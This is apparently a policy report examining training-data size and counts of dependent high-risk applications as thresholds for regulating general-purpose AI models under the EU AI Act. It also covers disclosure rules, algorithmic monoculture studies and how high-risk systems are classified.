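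The amount kept after filtering is a better measure, but developers do not train a model on every source exactly once. They may use a tenth of a large web crawl and repeat an encyclopedia five times. The amount of data used in training is the number of tokens in each training step multiplied by the number of steps. A million steps of 15 million tokens each come to 15 trillion tokens, whether the collection holds 5 trillion or 50 trillion.

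Counting unique text and counting every pass over it can give very different totals. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as an equal amount of new text would. After that, each pass helps less. Counting only unique text misses most of the benefit of a second or third pass, but counting every pass gives the fortieth as much weight as the first, even though it helps less.

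The number of tokens processed in training is still the best choice for a threshold meant to indicate capability. It is the D in the compute estimate C ≈ 6ND, so a regulator can compare it with the compute, and developers' training logs normally record it. If heavy repetition became common, legislators could count only the first four passes over the data.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

Most developers build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging pairs. Software starts with single bytes or characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token, and rare words stay in several pieces. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens.

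In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its Llama 2 tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token on a sample of English, and its Llama 3 tokenizer 3.94. The older tokenizer therefore produces about 24 per cent more tokens from the same text, so a corpus of 9 trillion tokens by the newer count would have about 11.2 trillion by the older. The tokenizers compared for Motif 3 differ by a similar amount.

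Differences between languages are much larger. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on translations of the same text and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. If the sample used to build a tokenizer contains little Burmese, for instance, few Burmese words become single tokens. A developer who trains mainly on languages that need more tokens would reach a token threshold with far less content than one who trains on English.

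Counting characters or bytes does not solve this problem. Chinese text uses far fewer characters than English text with the same content. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese or Hindi character usually three. Petrov and colleagues found that even for models that process characters or bytes directly, the same content takes over four times as many units in some languages as in others.

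Anyone with the files can count bytes without the developer's tokenizer. A rule based on bytes would have to specify plain, uncompressed text, since the code behind a web page can take up far more space than its words. Alternatively, a regulator could require every company to count with the same public tokenizer, whatever tokenizer the company uses in training. Neither method treats all languages equally, but both would stop the total from depending on the developer's choice of tokenizer.

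### Images, audio and video

Many models now train on more than text, and a developer can convert the same video into tokens in several ways. A transcript of an hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 text tokens. Sampling one frame per second from the same hour, at 250 tokens a frame, produces 900,000 tokens, 75 times as many.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than a million hours each of audio and video, and notes that some of each is represented by transcripts. At 12,000 tokens an hour, transcripts of a million hours would add only about 12 billion tokens to a text corpus of over 10 trillion.

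Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, took the opposite approach with its Inkling model. The company reports a single total of 45 trillion tokens for text, images, audio and video, as Willison notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that is text. Counting each type of data separately avoids arbitrary conversions, but it requires a threshold for each type and a decision about models that fall just short of several thresholds.

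### Synthetic, self-generated and inherited data

A model learns from synthetic text in the same way as from any other text, so there is little reason to leave it out of a count. Leaving it out would also let developers easily avoid the threshold by having another model paraphrase a web corpus and training on the paraphrase. Synthetic data is also hard to define. The European Commission's rules for public summaries include text that a provider generates to train a model directly on another model's outputs, but not the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data. A rewritten web page could plausibly fit either description.

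Reinforcement learning raises a different issue, because the model produces most of the text itself. Suppose a developer collects a million practice problems of 200 tokens each, and the model makes 100 attempts at each one, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The problems contain 200 million tokens and the attempts a trillion, 5,000 times as many. Adding the attempts to ordinary training text would be misleading, because the model gets feedback on every token it predicts in ordinary training but may get only a single score for a whole attempt in reinforcement learning. A regulator would do better to ask for the two totals separately.

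When a company trains an existing model further, the result keeps what the base model learned, so the count should also include the base model's training data. Otherwise, a company could buy or download a very capable model, train it on a little more text, and report only that text.

Distillation is a harder case because the new model is trained on its teacher's outputs, but not on the data that shaped them. Adding the teacher's data would soon make the totals unreasonably large. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which were probably trained on much of the same web text, so a full count would include that text again for each teacher. It makes more sense to count only the data the new model is trained on and have the developer name the teachers.

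### One corpus, seven totals

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. A developer training a new model collects 30 trillion tokens of web text and keeps 6 trillion after filtering. The developer also uses another model to generate 3 trillion tokens of textbooks and exercises, and keeps all of them. In the main training phase, the developer trains the new model on the filtered web text twice and the synthetic text once. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates another trillion tokens of practice attempts. The law sets a threshold of 10 trillion tokens.

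| Counting rule | Tokens | Over 10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| All text collected or generated, before filtering | 33 trillion | Yes |
| Filtered web text, counted once | 6 trillion | No |
| Filtered web text and synthetic text, counted once | 9 trillion | No |
| The same 9 trillion, recounted with a tokenizer that produces 24 per cent more tokens | 11.2 trillion | Yes |
| Filtered web text, with both passes counted | 12 trillion | Yes |
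| All text read in the main phase | 15 trillion | Yes |
| All text read in the main phase, plus practice attempts | 16 trillion | Yes |

Every row describes the same finished model. Suppose a second company now trains it on 7 trillion tokens of new text. If that company reports only those tokens, the improved model falls below the threshold, even though its training used 22 trillion tokens, not counting the practice attempts.

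### Public summaries in the EU

Companies disclose little about their training data when no law requires it. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave 13 developers an average of about 40 points out of 100. The researchers listed training data among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

The AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The form for this is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each type of data in the model's training set, the provider ticks one of three ranges:

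| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

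The top of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its bottom, so it would include both GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, and a model trained on 9 trillion. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the highest range also includes very different models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. A regulator could use these summaries to apply a threshold of 10 trillion tokens, where the highest range begins, but not one of 15 or 20 trillion.

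Earlier proposals would have produced more precise figures. Open Future (2024), a civil-society group, wanted providers to state the number of works and tokens, the size in gigabytes and the tokenization process. The AI Office (2025) presented a draft that January with a field for the number of tokens or bytes. The Commission settled on ranges it describes as very broad, to balance transparency against trade secrets. It designed the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a rough size is probably enough for that.

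The Commission settles some of the counting questions. Providers report the total size of their data across all sources, measured after pre-processing and before training. This most naturally means that they count filtered text once and include synthetic text, which would give the model in the example 9 trillion tokens and put it in the middle range. It is unclear whether practice attempts count, because the Commission wants summaries to cover every stage of training, but these attempts do not exist before training starts. Providers may leave out "dynamic" datasets and do not have to say which tokenizer they used. A company that modifies another provider's model enough to become the provider of a new one reports only the data it added, but it must name the original model.

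A few providers disclose more than the minimum. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models, reports 17 trillion text tokens and names the tokenizer used to count them. The institute also lists its datasets and is publishing the code that prepares them, so outsiders should be able to check the figure. By contrast, OpenAI selects the highest range for text for GPT-6 Astra without giving a number. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does the same for Claude Opus 5. Its description of the text corpus includes synthetic text and reinforcement learning prompts but does not mention the model's own attempts.

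Many summaries appeared late or not at all. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) developed a method for grading them and wrote in early 2026 that no major provider had published a summary for its new models. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on that method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. These grades cover the whole summary, so they do not measure how precisely a provider states the size of its data.

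The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Google and some other providers publish one summary for a whole family of models, even when they trained the models in significantly different ways. This is another obstacle to using the summaries for a threshold, because a threshold has to apply to a particular model and a regulator cannot work out one model's data from a description of the family.

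Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrections and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but Maynard notes that no outside auditor confirms the answers.

### The Code of Practice's documentation form

The AI Office can obtain better figures privately. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to documenting their models, and Oliver and Bommasani provide a form for this in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bommasani was vice-chair of the group that prepared this part of the code.

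Providers record the sizes of their training, testing and validation data separately in the *Model Documentation Form*, according to a copy on the website of the software vendor Dastra. They define the unit themselves and give each size to at least one significant figure, for example 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Under the form, the AI Office receives the items meant for it only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose of each request.

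One significant figure is enough to distinguish 3 trillion tokens from 30 trillion, but not to decide a case near a threshold, because a rounded figure of 1 × 10¹³ could mean anything from 9.5 trillion to just under 15 trillion. Letting providers choose the unit is a bigger problem, because one may count documents and another tokens. Still, the form is the best starting point among existing disclosures because it produces a number with a stated unit. The AI Office could follow up by asking how the provider treated repeated passes and synthetic text.

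### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. They must publish 12 items, including the number of data points in their datasets. The law allows general ranges, and estimates for dynamic datasets, but does not specify a unit (FindLaw, 2025). If a web page averages 1,000 tokens, a developer with 10 trillion tokens could count pages instead and report 10 billion data points.

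Given this freedom, the developers' filings vary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives "trillions of tokens" for text, images, audio and audiovisual content together, without distinguishing between models. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic wrote of "billions of tokens", and considers this too low by four to six orders of magnitude. Trillions can also be counted in billions, so the phrase is uninformative rather than false. In the EU, Anthropic later reported more than 10 trillion text tokens for Claude Opus 5.

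Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) gives its estimate in bytes instead, at 4 to 5 petabytes, mostly text. At about four bytes per token, 4 petabytes of plain English would be 1,000 trillion tokens, more than 20 times Inkling's total. Inflection is unlikely to have trained on that much, so the figure probably describes stored files, including web-page code and material the company later filtered out.

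In *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expected other developers to model their filings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, neither of which identified specific datasets. Goodwin also noted that the law does not define how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. The state's Attorney General would probably have to rely on general rules against unfair competition, and had not issued guidance as of January 2026.

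Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement in March 2026 because xAI had relied on generalities and had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors'. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

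A legal threshold could avoid much of this dispute, because a company can report its token count to a regulator in confidence. Sokhansanj notes that California's frontier AI law already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### How a provider could stay under a threshold

The AI Act lists data size as one factor in identifying models with systemic risk, but a fixed threshold would create a stronger incentive to report a low number. The easiest way to do this is to count the same data differently. If the law does not specify a tokenizer, a company can train with one and report the count from another that produces fewer tokens. In the example, this alone would reduce the reported count from 11.2 trillion tokens to 9 trillion without changing the model. A company could also classify a growing collection as dynamic and leave it out, or report videos as short transcripts.

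Splitting up the training takes more planning. The Commission's rules for summaries allow a provider that bases a new version on a model already on the market to summarize only the additional data. A company could release a model trained on 8 trillion tokens, train it on another 8 trillion, and release it again without reporting more than 10 trillion for either version. The new summary must link to the old one, so a regulator can add the figures, but the law would have to apply the threshold to the combined total.

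If the law counted only unique text, a company could also filter its corpus down to 5 trillion tokens and train a model on it three times. Judging by the research on repetition, the model would learn nearly as much as from 15 trillion tokens of new text.

A more detailed rule would stop most of this. It would require companies to count every token the model reads, including repeated passes, synthetic text and the base model's data, using an official tokenizer. Companies would report other types of data and practice attempts separately. The regulator could then compare the total with the training logs and the declared compute. Heim and Koessler rate training data as medium to high in difficulty of circumvention, but without such a rule, that rating looks too high for volume alone.

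Even the best counting rule cannot stop a company from honestly using less data, for example by relying on distillation and careful filtering.

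## Dependent high-risk applications as an indicator of impact

The Presidency's other metric, the number of high-risk applications that run on a model, is an attempt to measure how many hiring or credit decisions rely on that model. Training the model on less data does not change this reliance.

### What the number includes

The metric counts each high-risk system once, however many customers it has. If a software company builds a CV-ranking tool on a model and sells it to 500 employers, the tool adds one to the model's total. A bank's credit-scoring system also adds one. A tool that uses the same model to write advertisements adds nothing, however many people use it, because that is not a high-risk use under the AI Act.

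There are other ways to measure a model's impact. In December 2023, Stanford CRFM listed seven, including the number of paying customers, the number of queries sent to the model, and the total users of all the applications built on it. A month earlier, Bommasani's essay for Stanford CRFM had suggested counting the areas of Annex III in which a model is at work. Hiring and credit scoring would then count as two areas, whether three tools serve them or three hundred. Three invented models show how far these measures can diverge:

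| Model | All applications | High-risk applications | High-risk areas | Users of high-risk applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, popular in games and writing tools | 5,000 | 3 | 2 | 200,000 |
| B, popular with makers of hiring software | 400 | 300 | 1 | 30,000 |
| C, popular with public authorities | 60 | 40 | 6 | 5,000 |

Model A has the most applications and users, model B the most high-risk applications, and model C the widest spread.

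User numbers are a poor substitute for the other measures, because the people at risk are often not users. *A law for foundation models* (Zenner, 2023) describes a city that buys a hiring tool built on GPT-4. The city's staff use the tool, but its decisions affect job applicants. Google also argues, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, that a model with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google used this to argue against user thresholds, but it is also a reason to count high-risk applications, although Google opposed that too.

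### The argument from shared faults

The case for the metric rests on faults that spread from a model to everything built on it:

1. An application inherits faults from the model it runs on.
2. When many applications run on one model, a fault in the model can affect all of them at once.
3. Faults do the most damage in high-risk uses.
4. Therefore a model with many high-risk applications deserves extra scrutiny, even if other models are more capable.

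A fault can be a bias, a recurring factual error, a security weakness or an outage. Researchers have studied bias the most.

### Whether applications inherit a model's faults

Many companies adapt a model by prompting, which means writing instructions or examples for it without changing its parameters. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's biases persist when it is adapted this way. They gave versions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon a set of sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, both from the model's raw next-word preferences and from its answers to prompts. The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model, where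 1 is a perfect match.

A high correlation means the pattern of bias persists, but its size can still change. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut the smaller Llama model's average bias from 27.7 to 5.6 per cent when the sentence made clear who was meant, but the bias stayed at about 46 per cent when the sentence was ambiguous. Ranking job applicants is probably closer to the ambiguous case, since there is often no single right answer. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to remove bias, but none worked consistently across models and tasks.

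A system inherits less of a foundation model's bias when a company fine-tunes the model on its own data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that, in tasks such as working out people's occupations from online biographies, bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the finished systems' bias. A hiring tool that sends CVs to a hosted model with a page of instructions is therefore likely to share that model's biases, while a heavily fine-tuned tool may have acquired different ones, but the metric counts both equally.

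### How one fault reaches many applications

Outages are the easiest shared fault to observe. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported service failures within about an hour and a half of each other, and fixed them within two to three hours, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The coding tool Cursor, which depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, also had problems, as the Greek news site Protothema reported in *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini*.

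CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause for the outages. However, SpaceX reported a failure at a Memphis data centre that serves xAI's Grok and other companies' models, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. If the data centre was the shared weak point, counting the applications that depend on each model would not have revealed it.

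Customers notice an outage within minutes and can switch to another supplier, but a bias can go unnoticed for years. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture by analogy with planting a single crop. They showed that employers who all adopt the most accurate algorithm can make worse hires overall than if they had used different ones.

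For applicants, the danger is that every employer rejects the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' individual failure rates)

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of applicants are wrongly rejected by all three, and H is 1. If the employers use the same tool and make identical errors, all three wrongly reject the same 20 per cent, and H is 25. Auditing each employer separately would not reveal this difference, because each one's error rate is the same in both cases.

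Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected systems that share a foundation model to have a higher H, but their results were mixed. They built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems based on CLIP, a foundation model for images, had a lower H than systems trained from scratch, possibly because CLIP's much larger training set kept them from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the CLIP-based systems, those that left CLIP unchanged had a higher H than those that fine-tuned it. A good shared model can therefore reduce shared failures, but the effect depends on how companies adapt it.

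*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the algorithms used the results to decide whether to recommend them. On average, the algorithms turned down 41.8 per cent of applications. If decisions at that rate had been independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would have been turned down for all four, but the actual figure was 10 per cent. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent received no recommendation.

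For comparison, the same researchers examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which did not share a single screening company. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. However, the pymetrics algorithms were not foundation models, and very few people applied to different employers that used the same algorithm. The outcomes were probably similar partly because pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days. The pymetrics study is good evidence that a common supplier can link decisions at separate employers, but it does not measure how strongly a common foundation model would do so.

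Copies of one language model make similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. N copies are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand to less than 1.5. If several tools use the same model to assess an applicant, the applicant may be getting little more than one opinion.

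The metric also assumes that 300 hiring tools built on one model are more worrying than 300 spread over ten models. This is true only if different models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On a second set of questions, the figure for 349 models was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

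Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Even independent models will tend to fail the hardest questions, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. When Jo and colleagues took difficulty into account, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But their method can also hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method attributed shared errors to question difficulty, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. For their full set of 72 models, they could not tell whether shared errors reflected difficult questions or real similarity between the models.

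Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation suggests that using different models reduces the share of applicants rejected by every employer, but by less than fully independent choices would. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers all used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, so 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If the employers' choices were fully independent, 0.3 per cent would get none.

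Some of this agreement reflects good judgment. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models to choose between pairs of candidates for 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, 20.1 per cent of older candidates were usually rejected by at least nine models, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

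Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers use the same algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a market with a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

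This reasoning works when the number of jobs is fixed, but many high-risk decisions have no such limit. If lenders approve everyone who scores above a set level, a shared fault can reduce the total number of loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people under such a rule. They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. This strengthens the case for the metric, since a regulator who tests one widely used model can improve hundreds of tools.

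### Where faults do the most damage

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a political judgment about where errors matter most, and for many applications it is clearly reasonable. A fault in a hiring tool can keep someone out of work, which is worse than the annoyance caused by a fault in a game. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that links long unemployment to worse physical and mental health. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* notes that even small firms' models may end up in high-risk uses.

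The list is less helpful for harms that build up through applications it doesn't cover. If a coding assistant adds the same security hole to thousands of programs, the damage could exceed that of a biased hiring tool, but the assistant would not normally count as high-risk. Bommasani concedes that the metric ignores the effects of all systems outside the high-risk category. The number of high-risk applications is therefore best understood as a measure of a model's influence on decisions about people's rights and opportunities, not of its total impact on society.

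### An old model in many tools and a strong model in one laboratory

Suppose an older, mid-sized model runs inside 400 hiring and credit tools, each of which assesses 5,000 people a year, while only one laboratory uses a far stronger model. The older model contributes to 2 million assessments a year. If both models have an error rate of 1 per cent, the stronger model's errors will mostly waste researchers' time, while the older model will contribute to 20,000 wrongly low assessments a year. Some people will receive several of these because they apply to more than one employer or bank.

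A capability threshold would select only the laboratory's model, and a threshold of 100 high-risk applications would select only the older one. Both models need safeguards, but of different kinds. The older model needs tests for bias, warnings to customers before an update, and a way for people to report harm. Stanford CRFM proposed several such duties for high-impact models, including checks for bias in the training data, outside audits and a central platform for reporting harm. The laboratory's model may be able to help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, and a single theft of the model could do more harm than years of unfair rejections. It needs tests of dangerous abilities and good security before anyone else builds on it.

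If the same 400 tools were spread evenly over ten models, each would support 40 and none would reach the threshold. The total number of errors might be just as high, but someone wrongly rejected by one tool would have a better chance with the next, to the extent that the models make different errors.

### Too late to shape development

No applications depend on a model when it is released, so a popular model crosses the threshold only after its developer has chosen the data and finished training.

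Bommasani suggests a grace period between crossing the threshold and having to comply. This would give the provider time to prepare, but it would not let a regulator influence the original training, and it would delay the stricter duties further. If a model takes a year to reach the threshold and goes out of use after two years, a six-month grace period means the duties apply for only six months.

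The delay matters less for bias than for dangerous abilities. A provider that hosts its model can correct a bias in every application at once, but it cannot take back help that the model has given to an attacker. Companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model would have to install the correction themselves.

Zenner expects compute and investment to correlate with a model's later importance but gives no data. If so, a regulator could use compute and investment to decide which new models to watch, and use the number of applications to confirm or correct its choice. Zenner also proposes that the Commission regularly revise its list of important models and remove those that are no longer important.

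### Unequal applications and hidden dangers

A tool that ranks 200 applicants a year for one small firm adds as much to the number of dependent high-risk applications as a system that scores ten million borrowers. A tool that uses the model only to extract dates from CVs also counts as much as one that uses it to rank people. Bommasani accepts that applications differ in their consequences but thinks the metric may be good enough, just as the number of users is an imperfect but workable measure for online platforms. A regulator could improve the metric by weighting each application by the number of people it assesses. Counting high-risk areas instead of applications would not solve the problem, because a single small tool is enough to add an area.

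A more serious gap is that a model with no applications can still be dangerous. Google argued that risk comes from harmful capabilities, not from scale alone, and that malicious users will look for a suitable tool whether or not it is popular. It was criticizing thresholds based on user numbers, but the argument applies equally to counts of dependent applications. Lowering the threshold would not help, since every new model starts with no applications. The metric therefore cannot be the only criterion, although it can identify models whose ordinary faults affect many people.

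### Two sets of rules and the incentive to refuse customers

Google objected that this metric was imprecise and that it would put model providers under two regimes and two regulators. The AI Act already regulates high-risk systems, and the new tier would add duties for the models underlying them.

For most applications, these duties fall on different companies, such as a recruitment firm responsible for its hiring tool and a provider responsible for the underlying model. The duties overlap when one company provides both the model and the application, as Google might. Regulators could reduce this overlap by accepting the same test results for both purposes.

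Zenner points out that if general-purpose AI were regulated only in high-risk uses, as Google preferred, a company that builds on someone else's model could face penalties for faults in training data it cannot inspect. Hundreds of hiring firms would also have to test the same model separately, even though its provider could run many of the tests once.

The metric could also encourage providers to turn high-risk customers away. If the threshold were 100, a provider with 99 high-risk applications could ban new ones in its terms of use. The exemptions Google requested for models that serve only low-risk applications would strengthen this incentive. Turning customers away would have some benefits: a provider that will not check its model for bias should perhaps not supply it for hiring, and new tools would be spread over more models. But the rejected customers might choose a worse model that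 nobody examines. Regulators could weaken the incentive by increasing the duties gradually instead of imposing them all at the hundredth application.

Developers of open-weight models do not have this option in practice, because they cannot control or monitor what others build. High-risk applications built by others could put such a model over the threshold, even if its developer is a university with no income from it. Zenner would include open-source models only if they have a commercial background and strong financial support from companies.

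## Counting dependent high-risk applications consistently

A count of dependent high-risk applications has to come from the companies that make them, because even a developer that hosts its own model often does not know what its customers use it for. Their reports can be added together only if the companies all mean the same thing by "high-risk" and "built on".

### What makes a system high-risk

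Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second is to have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to chat assistants and other systems with many uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the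 provider's advertising promotes it.

A system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, because the provider has to classify it before launch. A count of high-risk systems will therefore include products with no customers unless the law excludes them.

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some Annex III systems. The system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
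- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare material for a later assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission's *Employment* page applies these rules to hiring. A tool that scores applicants' answers is high-risk, but one that only schedules interviews, or only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, is exempt. A separate tool that extracts dates from CVs would probably not be counted either.

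Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, though authorities can ask for the written assessment. *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds the draft guidelines still unclear on how the exemption will work. Until they are clearer, two companies with nearly identical tools could reach different conclusions, and only one of the tools would be counted as high-risk.

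### Estimates of the high-risk share

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. For a model with 200 applications, that would mean 10 to 30 high-risk ones. Studies of real systems have produced a much wider range.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study of more than 100 AI systems for use in companies, applied the drafts that were then under negotiation. It put 18 per cent of the systems in the high-risk category and 42 per cent in the low-risk category, and left 40 per cent unclear. The true share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, or 36 to 116 of the 200 applications. If the threshold were 100, the unclear cases would decide whether the model crossed it. appliedAI grouped these cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

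The final Act did not remove all of this doubt. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* draws on public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and their 2,451 uses of AI. A language model made a first classification and legal experts reviewed it, but they could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 25.4 per cent had at least one high-risk use, before any exemptions.

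The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate was too low for German startups. However, the startups had about four uses each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6.5 per cent of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range.

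Of the 111 startups working on generative AI, 12.6 per cent were high-risk, half the overall share. The lower figure is probably the better guide for this metric, because generative products are the most likely to run on a foundation model.

Many of the unclear cases depended on details that outsiders cannot see. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but can become high-risk if it relies on characteristics of the employees. Providers know which of these their software uses, so a legal duty to register should leave fewer unclear cases than a study of websites. But classification can also require both technical and legal expertise, and a small company may not have both. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), only the computer scientists on the team recognised some systems as high-risk, and only the lawyers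 recognised others.

### When a system is built on a model

A workable definition counts a system as built on a model if the model, or a modified copy of it, produces output that the system uses for its high-risk purpose. This covers the simplest case, a tool that sends CVs to a hosted model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). It excludes a model that only helped programmers write the tool's code, because that model does not help assess applicants.

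Applications built on a fine-tuned copy should count towards the base model, because the copy starts from the base model's parameters. If each copy were counted separately, a popular open-weight model could support hundreds of hiring tools without any one copy reaching a threshold. The provider should still disclose the fine-tuning, because heavy fine-tuning can replace the base model's biases with new ones.

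**Distilled models.** A hiring tool that runs on one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen contains none of the parameters of R1, the teacher model. An outage at DeepSeek would not affect a company running its own copy, but the copy might have picked up a bias from R1's answers. Under the definition above, the tool counts towards Qwen and not R1. A register could list R1 separately as a teacher, so that a regulator who finds a fault in R1 can identify other applications that might share it.

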